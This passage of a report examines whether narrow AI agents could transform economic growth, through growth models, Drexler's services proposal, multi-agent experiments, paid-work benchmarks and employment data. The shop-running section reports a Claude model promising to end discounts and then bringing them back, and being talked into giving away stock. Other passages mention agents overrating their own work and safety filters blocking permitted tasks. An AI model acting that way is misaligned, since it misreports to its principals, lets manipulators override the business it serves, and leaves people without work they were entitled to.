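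Hanson tried a simple version of this in 2001, in which technology improves with experience. The results are extremely sensitive to labour's weight. Reducing it from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the time output takes to double from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. Computers have surely taken over more than 4% of human work since 2001, and growth has not sped up like this, so that version of the model can't be right with those numbers. Hanson preferred his more conservative estimates.

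Korinek and Suh offer a more useful condition. Let r be the share of research tasks that machines can do, p the share of production tasks that they can do, and d a measure of how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth keeps accelerating if

r > d × (1 − p)

Doubling the level of technology makes the next 1% improvement take twice as much research if d is 1, and eight times as much if d is 3. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that d is about 3 for the American economy. If machines can do equal shares of research and production, the threshold is three-quarters of all tasks when d is 3 and half when d is 1.

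In the model, output becomes infinite within a finite time once the economy passes this threshold. No real economy could do that, and Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to eventually slow growth. But if the condition is even roughly right, machines could cause a growth explosion while people still did a quarter of the work.

However, this result assumes an elasticity of 1, unlike the rest of the paper. Research probably has severe bottlenecks. A laboratory with many good ideas for new drugs still has to test them, which can take years. METR's tests also suggest that models are still weak at the judgement that research needs.

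If research tasks have an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of them multiplies research effort by 4, just as it does with output. Technology at first improves four times as fast. But if d is 3, the easy ideas run out, and the boost fades by the time technology is about 1.6 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. Automating 90% of research tasks raises that figure to about 4.6. Both gains are large, but the faster improvement is temporary in either case.

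The gains could continue if new technology kept automating more of the research. For technology to keep improving by 10% a year with a fixed number of human researchers, machines would have to take over about 13% of the remaining research tasks every year. After 30 years, people would be doing less than 2% of the original tasks. Partly automated research can therefore sustain fast growth for a while, but if the automated tasks are poor substitutes for the ones people still do, that growth can last only if research becomes almost fully automated.

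That is a weaker requirement than human-level AI, because a machine could be excellent at research without being able to nurse a patient or run a restaurant. But it is still far beyond a swarm of insect-like machines, because a research system has to choose questions, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and make sense of unexpected results.

### Which kind of shift needs generality

Eliminating an occupation clearly doesn't need a general machine, as the history of telephone operators shows.

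A one-off rise in output on the scale of the Industrial Revolution doesn't strictly require broadly human-level machines. Korinek notes that output in advanced countries has grown about 20-fold since the Industrial Revolution. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the economy could repeat that gain if machines made about 78% of tasks free. At 0.2 it would take about 91%, and at 0.8 only about 45%. Such machines could still fail at many things people do. But they would have to do a large share of both physical and desk work at almost no cost, which is much more than any collection of narrow machines has achieved.

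The argument that machines must be general is strongest for a lasting jump in the growth rate. Unless tasks substitute for each other much better than most of these models assume, machines have to keep taking over bottlenecks, including new ones that nobody has planned for. Engineers could in principle build a narrow machine for each bottleneck, but they would have to do so faster and faster, which is plausible only if machines can do most of the engineering.

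Even then, the machines would need a different kind of generality from the one most definitions of AGI describe. If a machine scored 100 on the cognitive definition but had no body, the supply of builders and electricians could still limit growth. Growth might not be limited at all if a set of machines could do all the building, wiring and research but couldn't write a decent novel or comfort a grieving family.

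## Whether many limited software agents add up to general competence

One machine wouldn't have to do all the building, wiring and research in an economy. A company divides its work among clerks, drivers and chemists, none of whom could do all of it. If engineers can combine limited machines into general competence in the same way, a lasting jump in growth doesn't require any one machine at human level, unless combining them itself takes human-level understanding. Much of the disagreement between the two economic positions is about whether it does.

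Software is the easiest place to study whether many limited agents add up to general competence, because programmers can copy and connect software agents cheaply. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to choose one action after another, such as searching the web or running code, and reacts to the results.

### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler made the fullest proposal of this kind, which he calls comprehensive AI services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. The set becomes comprehensive because one of the services develops new ones. It interprets what a customer wants, suggests designs, tests them and upgrades them later.

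Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a patch of the space. A neural network could turn a request into a long list of numbers, and a program would pick the service whose list was closest. The online retailer Alibaba already matches customers to products in roughly this way. A request to judge distances in a Martian landscape might land near a service for desert scenes, which engineers or other services could adapt. If a request fell into a gap between patches, a slower and more expensive service would train a new system to fill it.

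Drexler supports this with the example of human organisations, where nobody has to master organic chemistry, finance and customer relations at once. He also describes a translation system that contained thousands of small networks. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them, and during training they came to specialise in different aspects of the text, although nobody had assigned the specialities. He argues that a single general machine would need all the same functions, so it looks simpler only because they are hidden. That seems right, but it doesn't show that separate services would be easier to build.

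Drexler's proposal still includes general competence. He writes that the "C" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. A complete set of services would be human-level AI spread across many programs. People could use each service as soon as it was ready, so the economy could change before the set was complete.

### The case for one system

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the idea with Drexler several times and replied to it in *Comments on CAIS* in January 2019. He was broadly sympathetic to Drexler's claim that services will be able to replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single machine that is better than people at nearly everything. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as they do.

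Ngo doubted that services could keep up with a unified system on harder work, for three main reasons:

- **Some tasks don't divide easily.** While writing his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and it changed as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could understand an idea and hand that understanding to another service that writes essays.
- **Tasks share faculties.** People use mostly the same mental abilities for everything they do. If many services need those abilities, it is probably more efficient to build them once, in a system that can also pick up new tasks quickly.
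- **Something has to combine the services.** Putting them together for an unfamiliar task takes a broad understanding of the world.

Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer the last point by building the overseer out of services too. Only experience can then settle whether an overseer made of services can compete with one that isn't.

Language models have so far been evidence for Ngo's view on shared faculties. Drexler thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating French. Specialised programs still play the best Go, but a single language model can now translate, write programs and describe photographs. But firms often instruct such a model to do one job at a time, so one general system can supply many of Drexler's services.

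### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested how far very limited agents can get when somebody has already divided up the work. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

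In earlier tests, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row, which is the problem of accumulating errors that LeCun described.

The researchers' system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate call to a language model:

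1. A program sends the model the rules, a method for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model replies with one move and the position that results.
3. The program throws away any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, because the model is more likely to be confused when it produces one.
4. The program keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
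5. It accepts that answer and sends the new position to the next call.

#### Why voting works

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that all the wrong votes agree with each other, and that the votes are independent. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains k more right votes than wrong ones. If every vote in it were reversed, the wrong answer would win, and this reversed sequence is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. That factor is the same for every sequence, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins the vote. The chance of getting all s steps right is therefore

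P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

With p at 0.99 and a lead of three, the odds of a correct decision are 99³, or about 970,000 to 1. The puzzle needs slightly more than 970,000 decisions, so on average about one will be wrong, and the chance that none will be is 34%. A lead of four raises the odds to about 96 million to 1 and the chance of a perfect solution to 99%.

| Lead required | One vote in 10 wrong | One in 100 wrong | One in 1,000 wrong |
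|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0% | About 0% | 35% |
| 3 | About 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | About 0% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task. At p = 0.99, making the task a thousand times as long adds only one or two votes to the lead. But the steps have to be small. A single call that had to make 1,000 moves would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so a vote would almost never include two correct answers.

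Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. The model made roughly one mistake per thousand short replies. When an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. More advanced reasoning models had similar error rates per move and would have cost thousands of dollars more.

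Voting is a good answer to the worry that small failure rates add up along a production line of simple machines. It detects faults even though no part of the system has a list of the right answers.

#### What the puzzle supplied

The prompt contained a complete method for an even number of disks. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the next move shifts the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the next move is the only legal one that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A finite-state machine with two states could follow this method if it could compare the top disks on the pegs. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short program would solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether language models can reliably carry out a long procedure, and deliberately did not test whether models can devise one.

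The steps were also easy to check. Each had one right answer in a fixed format, so a program could tell whether two votes matched, whereas two good letters to an angry customer would rarely match word for word. The researchers could also work out the correct moves in advance, so they could measure the model's error rate before choosing how large a lead to require. A firm automating its complaints department would have no answer key for measuring errors this way.

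Finally, the errors were mostly independent. The researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it never failed on the same step both times. In the full run, however, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Some of the wrong answers came from the same mistake of reading the bottom disk of a stack as the top one. The right answer eventually won, but it might not have if the mistake had been more common. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, requiring a larger lead lowers the chance that the right answer wins, from 23% with a lead of three votes to 2% with a lead of ten.

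Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which some agents propose ways to split a problem in two, others solve the pieces, and others vote on the proposals and the combined answers. It multiplied five-digit numbers correctly every time and six-digit numbers about 95% of the time. This is a start on Ngo's problem of who combines the services, but people worked out how to split multiplication long ago. Nobody has a similar method for rescuing a failing restaurant, and the researchers leave open whether every important problem can be split into such small steps.

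### When groups of agents help

Most work doesn't come with a complete method, so agents have to decide what to do as well as do it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups on six tests of this kind: web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office tasks, software engineering and command-line work. It covered 260 combinations of model, test and group structure. Single agents and groups had the same tools, instructions and total computation, so a group couldn't do better just by using more computation.

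There were four kinds of group. In an independent group, the agents worked alone and a program pooled their results. A centralised group had a coordinator that handed out work and checked it. The agents in a decentralised group sent messages to each other, and a hybrid group had both a coordinator and messages between the other agents. The results varied enormously:

| Test | Group | Change from a single agent's score |
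|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | 80.8% higher |
| Web browsing | Decentralised | 9.2% higher |
| Planning in a game | All four kinds | 39% to 70% lower |

These are relative changes, so a rise of 80.8% would take a score of 30 to about 54. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can look at a company's sales while another looks at its debts. In the planning game, each step depends on the ones before it. An agent working alone can see the whole history, but agents in a group have to condense what they know into messages, which loses details. The group also uses part of its budget on the messages.

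MAKER's puzzle was also a long sequence of dependent steps, yet splitting it up worked perfectly. The difference is probably in what the agents had to pass on. The positions of 20 disks fit into a few lines, and the next agent needs only those and the method. A half-finished plan is much harder to hand over. MAKER also used at least three model calls for every move, whereas Kim and colleagues held the amount of computation fixed.

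By the researchers' measure, independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised groups, where a coordinator could catch some of them. The independent groups were the most like a swarm, with no one in charge, and were the worst at containing errors. Ants manage without a coordinator by leaving scent trails for each other, but the agents in these groups did not communicate at all.

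Groups also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already scored above about 45%. As models improve, single agents will pass that level on more tasks, and the case for using groups on those tasks will weaken. Groups could still be useful on tasks that are still too hard for one agent.

Kim and colleagues turned these patterns into a formula that picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. It predicted the scores themselves much less well, accounting for only about 37% of the variation. An engineer could use it to decide whether to build a group, but not to tell whether the group would do the job well enough.

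Those tests left out customers. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) examines settings where the user can also act, as when a support agent asks a caller to restart a router. It concludes that for this kind of work "the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design". That fits with the overhead of passing on information, since a group has to keep every member up to date on what the caller has said and done. Much paid work involves customers, so this is a more serious limit than poor results in a planning game.

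### Companies and markets made of agents

All of these groups had a designer. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues suggest that general intelligence might instead first emerge from a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent on their own. They call this network a patchwork AGI.

Limited software agents could add up to general competence in two ways. They could form groups that act as a unit, like a company whose staff are all software. They could also trade with each other in markets, where prices combine what many separate agents know. Gode and Sunder's random traders show that very simple participants can trade this way surprisingly well, at least when someone else designs the market and tells them what the goods are worth.

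Companies and markets achieve things that no individual could, which is why both Drexler and Tomašev find the comparison attractive. But everyone in a human company is generally intelligent. A warehouse worker who notices water coming through the ceiling will tell someone, although it isn't in the job description. When a new kind of problem turns up between two departments, somebody from one of them usually works out what to do. A network of narrow agents can do this only if a designer anticipated the problem or one agent is much less narrow than the rest. Human organisations are therefore strong evidence that general workers can achieve more together, but much weaker evidence that narrow agents can become general by being combined.

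However, a patchwork might not need to be as complete as a company of people. If it covered 95% of the tasks in an industry and people handled the rest, it would have large economic effects without being generally intelligent. The size of those effects would depend on how much the remaining 5% slowed down the rest.

### Small models and simple machines

A network of agents also doesn't need its most powerful model for every task. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that most agents send all their requests to one large, general model, though the requests are often fairly simple. They recommend moving much of this work to smaller models. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends small models by default, with large ones as a fallback for the hardest cases, such as complex reasoning, very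 long documents and judgements that affect safety.

If a small model cost a twentieth as much per request and could handle 90% of requests, using it for those and the large model for the rest would cut the bill by about 85%. MAKER supports the general idea, since its small model made about as few mistakes per move as the more advanced ones. But the system can still do only what the large model can do, and it needs a way to identify hard requests. If the small model misclassifies a difficult legal question as easy, it won't pass the question on to the large one.

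"Small" is also relative. The smallest model that Meyerson and colleagues tested has 3.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns in training. Even at one byte each, they would take up about 300,000 times as much memory as the program that ran Brooks's walking robot Genghis. Developers train such models on enormous amounts of text, and the model that moves one disk can also summarise a letter or write a passable limerick.

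Each of MAKER's agents has a tiny job, but all of them are calls to one fairly general model, more than three million calls in total. Some of Drexler's services would also use broad abilities for a narrow job. He thinks the best translation service would have broad knowledge of the world, including psychology, history and engineering, but use it only to translate. The success of such systems is weak evidence about what a million thermostats, or a million robots like Genghis, could do.

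Once somebody has written a method down as exact rules, a very simple machine, like the two-state machine that could solve the puzzle, can follow it using far less computing power than a language model. But that machine can do nothing else, and an engineer would have to redesign it for the next puzzle. A language model's extra complexity lets it start on a different job as soon as it gets new instructions in ordinary English. This flexibility, which an insect-like machine lacks, would let a firm use the same agents for thousands of small tasks that aren't worth an engineer's time.

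A possibility between the two economic positions is that models well below human level, but general enough to follow instructions, could do most of the steps in a large amount of work, while people or a few more capable models divided up the work and handled the exceptions. No single machine would have to match a person. But if people had to divide up the work, that would become a bottleneck too, because employees would spend more of their time deciding what the agents should do as their firm added more of them.

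## How much paid work machines can do when tested

A firm that uses software agents needs to know how much of a job they can do before a person has to step in. Since 2025, several groups have tested this on work that someone had paid for, or on close imitations of it. In autumn 2025, the best score was almost 50% on one of these tests and 2.5% on another.

### Specified tasks: GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval, a test of AI models, around 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The tasks involve producing work such as legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). The average task would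 take an expert about seven hours.

The main results come from 220 of the tasks, graded like this:

1. A model receives a request and any files it needs, and produces the finished document.
2. An expert in the same occupation compares this with a human professional's version. Neither has a label.
3. The model's score is the share of comparisons in which its version wins or ties.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so many of the comparisons must have been close. The experts may also have recognised some of the models, since Grok's answers occasionally included its name.

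OpenAI has since reported about 71% for GPT-5.2, in December 2025, and 83% for GPT-5.4, in March 2026. It now also uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. In November 2026 it claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI measured its own models for all of these later figures, and a gain of 6.2 points doesn't show how close a model is to a professional.

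### Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can complete entire freelance projects, such as making a 3D model of a ring, an animated advertisement or a floor plan. Its 240 projects are mostly past work bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The freelancers took 29 hours on average, though half the projects took less than 11.5 hours. The average price was $633 and the median $200.

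Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work. The best agent at first, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a total of about $144,000.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. It is more reassuring that the researchers audited every piece of work that evaluators had accepted.

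The best score has risen very quickly since then:

| Date | Best agent | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The October score comes from Scale Labs, which runs the test with the Center, and the November score comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a report by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Over the whole period, the score doubled about every three months. It can double only once more before it approaches 100%.

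Better models explain only part of the rise, because the test conditions also became more generous. The original budget was $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July the Center for AI Safety was allowing $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, with up to 24 hours of running time. It had also added a second agent to criticise the first's work.

These budgets are large compared with what freelancers charge. If an agent spent $150 on every project and clients accepted 41.3% of the results, each accepted project would cost about $363. That is more than the median freelance price but less than the mean, and it doesn't include paying someone to check the work. The cost may fall quickly. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on another test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task.

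### Why the first scores were so far apart

In autumn 2025, the best model nearly matched professionals on GDPval, while the best agent failed 39 of 40 projects on the RLI. Both tests compare the machine's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success, so the scoring rule can't explain much of the difference.

The length of the projects doesn't explain the results either. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long people took, agents did no worse on the longer ones. Agents still couldn't do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, may therefore be a poor guide to other kinds of work.

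The type of work probably matters most. GDPval involves many documents, slides and spreadsheets, while the RLI deliberately includes much more design, video, audio and architecture. Models' early successes on the RLI were mostly in tasks they already did well, such as writing reports, creating logos and sound effects, and coding interactive charts.

RLI projects also often consist of several files that have to fit together. A slightly ugly slide deck might still tie with a professional's, but an architect's client can't use a floor plan that doesn't match the sketches. In about 15% of cases the parts of the agents' work were inconsistent, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. About 36% of the work was incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client had asked for.

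Many of these projects also require specialised programs that people operate with a mouse. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked by typing commands and 0.8% when it used the screen.

Both tests leave out much of what a job involves. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that machines could do whole digital professions. GDPval's prompts supply all the context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that removing some of it made models do worse. The RLI excludes projects that require talking with a client or working in a team.

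### Partial credit and finished work

A lot of office work consists of moving information between programs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) imitates this with desktop tasks, most of which need at least two applications or services. Agents take more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original OSWorld. The benchmark has 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

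Researchers report two scores for the test. The full-completion score counts only tasks that an agent gets entirely right, while the partial score averages how well it did on each task (*LongHorizon-Harness*, 2026). OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The software company Vellum lists 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and says Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

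An agent could score 72.6% by completing 72.6% of the tasks and making no progress on the rest, or by getting nearly three-quarters of the way through every task. An employer would much prefer the first agent, because somebody would have to find and complete the unfinished part of each task the second one did.

A model's partial score can be much higher than its full score, because missing a single requirement means the task isn't fully completed. If a model has an 85% chance of meeting each of a task's 20 requirements, independently of the others, its partial score averages 85%, but it fully completes only about 4% of such tasks.

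AA-Briefcase, a 2026 test from the company Artificial Analysis, gave a similar result. Its projects would take people weeks and rely on facts scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

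GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, also requires agents to find the facts themselves. In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company, and the agent must search roughly 2,000 files for the information it needs, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. The test covers 11 fields and limits each task to eight hours by default.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 12% of the tasks. Every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance, according to a Turkish report, Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Safety filters lowered some scores by interfering with tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. The start-ups that wrote the tasks also benefit if current models fail, because they sell training data to AI companies, but that incentive probably doesn't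 explain all of the zeros.

### Running a shop

In all these tests, the agent moves on to the next task without having to deal with the results of the last one, whereas a shopkeeper who sets a bad price will still have the problem next week.

In 2025 Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with help from the AI testing company Andon Labs. The model chose the stock, looked for suppliers, set prices and chatted with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15. It also gave a discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the model announced a plan to end the discounts, but offered them again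 within days.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported a second trial with newer models and better tools. The agent had to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic also added an agent to act as chief executive, which helped less. The chief executive agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

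Customers could still talk the shopkeeper into bad decisions. When Anthropic put a similar shop in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, journalists persuaded the shopkeeper to give away most of the stock, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Most customers of a real business wouldn't try this hard to ruin it, but some would.

Except for the newspaper's trial, these accounts come from Anthropic itself, and the models tested are now old. Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, finished with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000.

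### Doing research

AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, and they publish figures on how much the models do. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

People still choose what the agents work on. They also had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI put the agents' work at 3.1 workdays, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

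In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make these ratings. Agents on the RLI tend to overrate their own work, so these models might overrate Claude's role too.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are both self-reported, and outsiders can't check them. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried an independent test:

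1. They found two unpublished papers whose authors had submitted them to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
2. They gave agents the central question of each paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing.
3. The original authors graded what the agents produced.

The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on one answer may judge a different one too harshly. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, with a check on one paper using GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models are older than Astra.

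These results fit OpenAI's account quite well. OpenAI's agents work on tasks researchers have already defined, whereas the agents in the independent test had to work out for themselves which experiments would answer the question. METR's staff found that models lacked similar judgement when designing new AI evaluations.

### What the failures have in common

A machine may fail at a paid task because it lacks one particular skill, which engineers might supply by adding another narrow system, or because it lacks an ability that almost every job needs. If most failures are of the first kind, a large enough collection of narrow systems could eventually do most of this work.

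| Failure | Example | Could another narrow system fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken output | An empty or corrupted file | Yes, a program could try to open every file |
| Weak specialist skill | Transcribing music | Probably |
| Not noticing errors | A house that changes between views | Only for kinds of error that somebody has anticipated |
| Missing unstated requirements | Details that matter only when read alongside another document | Rarely |
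| Not learning from experience | Bringing back the shop's discounts | Partly, by enforcing fixed procedures |

Some of the evidence supports the narrow explanation. About 18% of the agents' work in the first RLI tests had technical problems such as corrupted files. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares, which Patwardhan and colleagues eliminated just by changing the prompt. The shop became much more profitable with better tools and a few required checks. A missing skill also best explains why agents can fail at jobs that people can do quickly.

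But the same GDPval experiment suggests that many errors have a deeper cause. The new prompt also included an instruction to check the work carefully. GPT-5 then inspected its output visually in 97% of cases, up from 15%, yet serious formatting errors in its PowerPoint files fell only from 86% to 64%, and its success rate against the human experts rose by just five percentage points. In many cases GPT-5 must have looked at a bad slide and either missed the problem or failed to fix it.

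Models also have trouble checking other models' work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the RLI and adjusted it until its acceptance rate for older models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then accepted more of the newer models' projects than people did: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why such work is difficult to judge. It had to redesign a bathroom and produce a realistic picture of the result. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator and did not show GPT-5.5's 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, which takes computer skills that the agents lack.

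Extra tools have not been enough either. In the July tests, each agent had more than 30 professional programs for 3D modelling, video, sound and other work, but GPT-5.5 completed only 6.3% of projects and Fable 5 completed 15.8%. Fable 5's larger budget may explain some of the difference, but the gap suggests that success depends heavily on the model that chooses and uses the tools.

Adding a critic improved the results. Drexler could fairly call the critic a service, but its role is harder than it sounds. It takes a fairly general model to open unfamiliar files, compare them with the brief and judge them as a demanding client would.

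The errors also change as models improve. On AA-Briefcase, weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. Similarly, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* lists keeping track of constraints and verifying the result among the main difficulties on OSWorld 2.0. These abilities matter in nearly every office job.

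So missing narrow skills explain many of the failures of 2025, but the evidence suggests that the strongest models' remaining failures come mainly from missing general abilities. The evidence is weakest for one of those abilities, learning on the job, because almost all of these tests start each task afresh and so can't measure it.

Models also have the supposedly "missing" abilities to some degree. HiL-Bench, a separate test from Scale Labs, measures whether agents notice that they lack information and ask a suitable question. In October the best model scored about 80% and Astra about 65%. The RLI score also rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in four months, which would be surprising if general abilities had not improved, though Fable 5.2 might simply have had more training on 3D models and videos.

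Even so, narrow checks written in advance can miss problems, as can rules for clearing a stranger's kitchen, because nobody can list everything a client might object to. For example, a client might object to an advertisement for a tree-care company in which the man up the tree isn't wearing a helmet.

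## What has happened to employment, wages and output

An agent that can produce an acceptable advertisement doesn't necessarily put anybody out of work. A firm first has to decide to use it. The agent has to be cheaper than a person, even after the firm pays someone to check its work, and somebody has to accept responsibility for its mistakes. Even then, the firm might give its employees different work, or lower its prices and sell more, instead of employing fewer people.

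These steps can turn a large capability into a small effect. Suppose machines can do half the tasks in an occupation, but only a fifth of employers use them, and only for a third of the tasks they could do. If each of those tasks takes 40% less labour, the occupation needs about 1.3% less labour to produce the same output. A small rise in demand for that output could offset the reduction.

Managers also distinguish between kinds of work. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms and asked them to imagine needing extra capacity for a long time. Some read that the work was standardised, others that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. On a five-point scale, the second group was 0.54 points less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee. The scenario was hypothetical, but the managers also expected AI to reduce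 their actual hiring over the next two years, especially of juniors.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports that the bureau broadened the question in November 2025, from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function. Figures from before and after the change therefore aren't comparable. On the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

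A firm counts as a user whether it has automated a whole department or has one employee who drafts emails with a chatbot. The consulting firm McKinsey asks about more serious use. In its 2026 survey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies may need more time to profit from agents, or competition may be forcing them to pass the savings on to customers.

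### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most widely discussed evidence of lost jobs comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, then compared employment in June 2026 with that in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

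Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs.

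Firms mostly created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. Neither base pay nor the employment of experienced workers showed a similar divergence. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so there was no sign of widespread job losses.

Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with AI. The estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks when the comparison allows for these differences:

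| What the comparison allows for | Gap for workers aged 22 to 25 |
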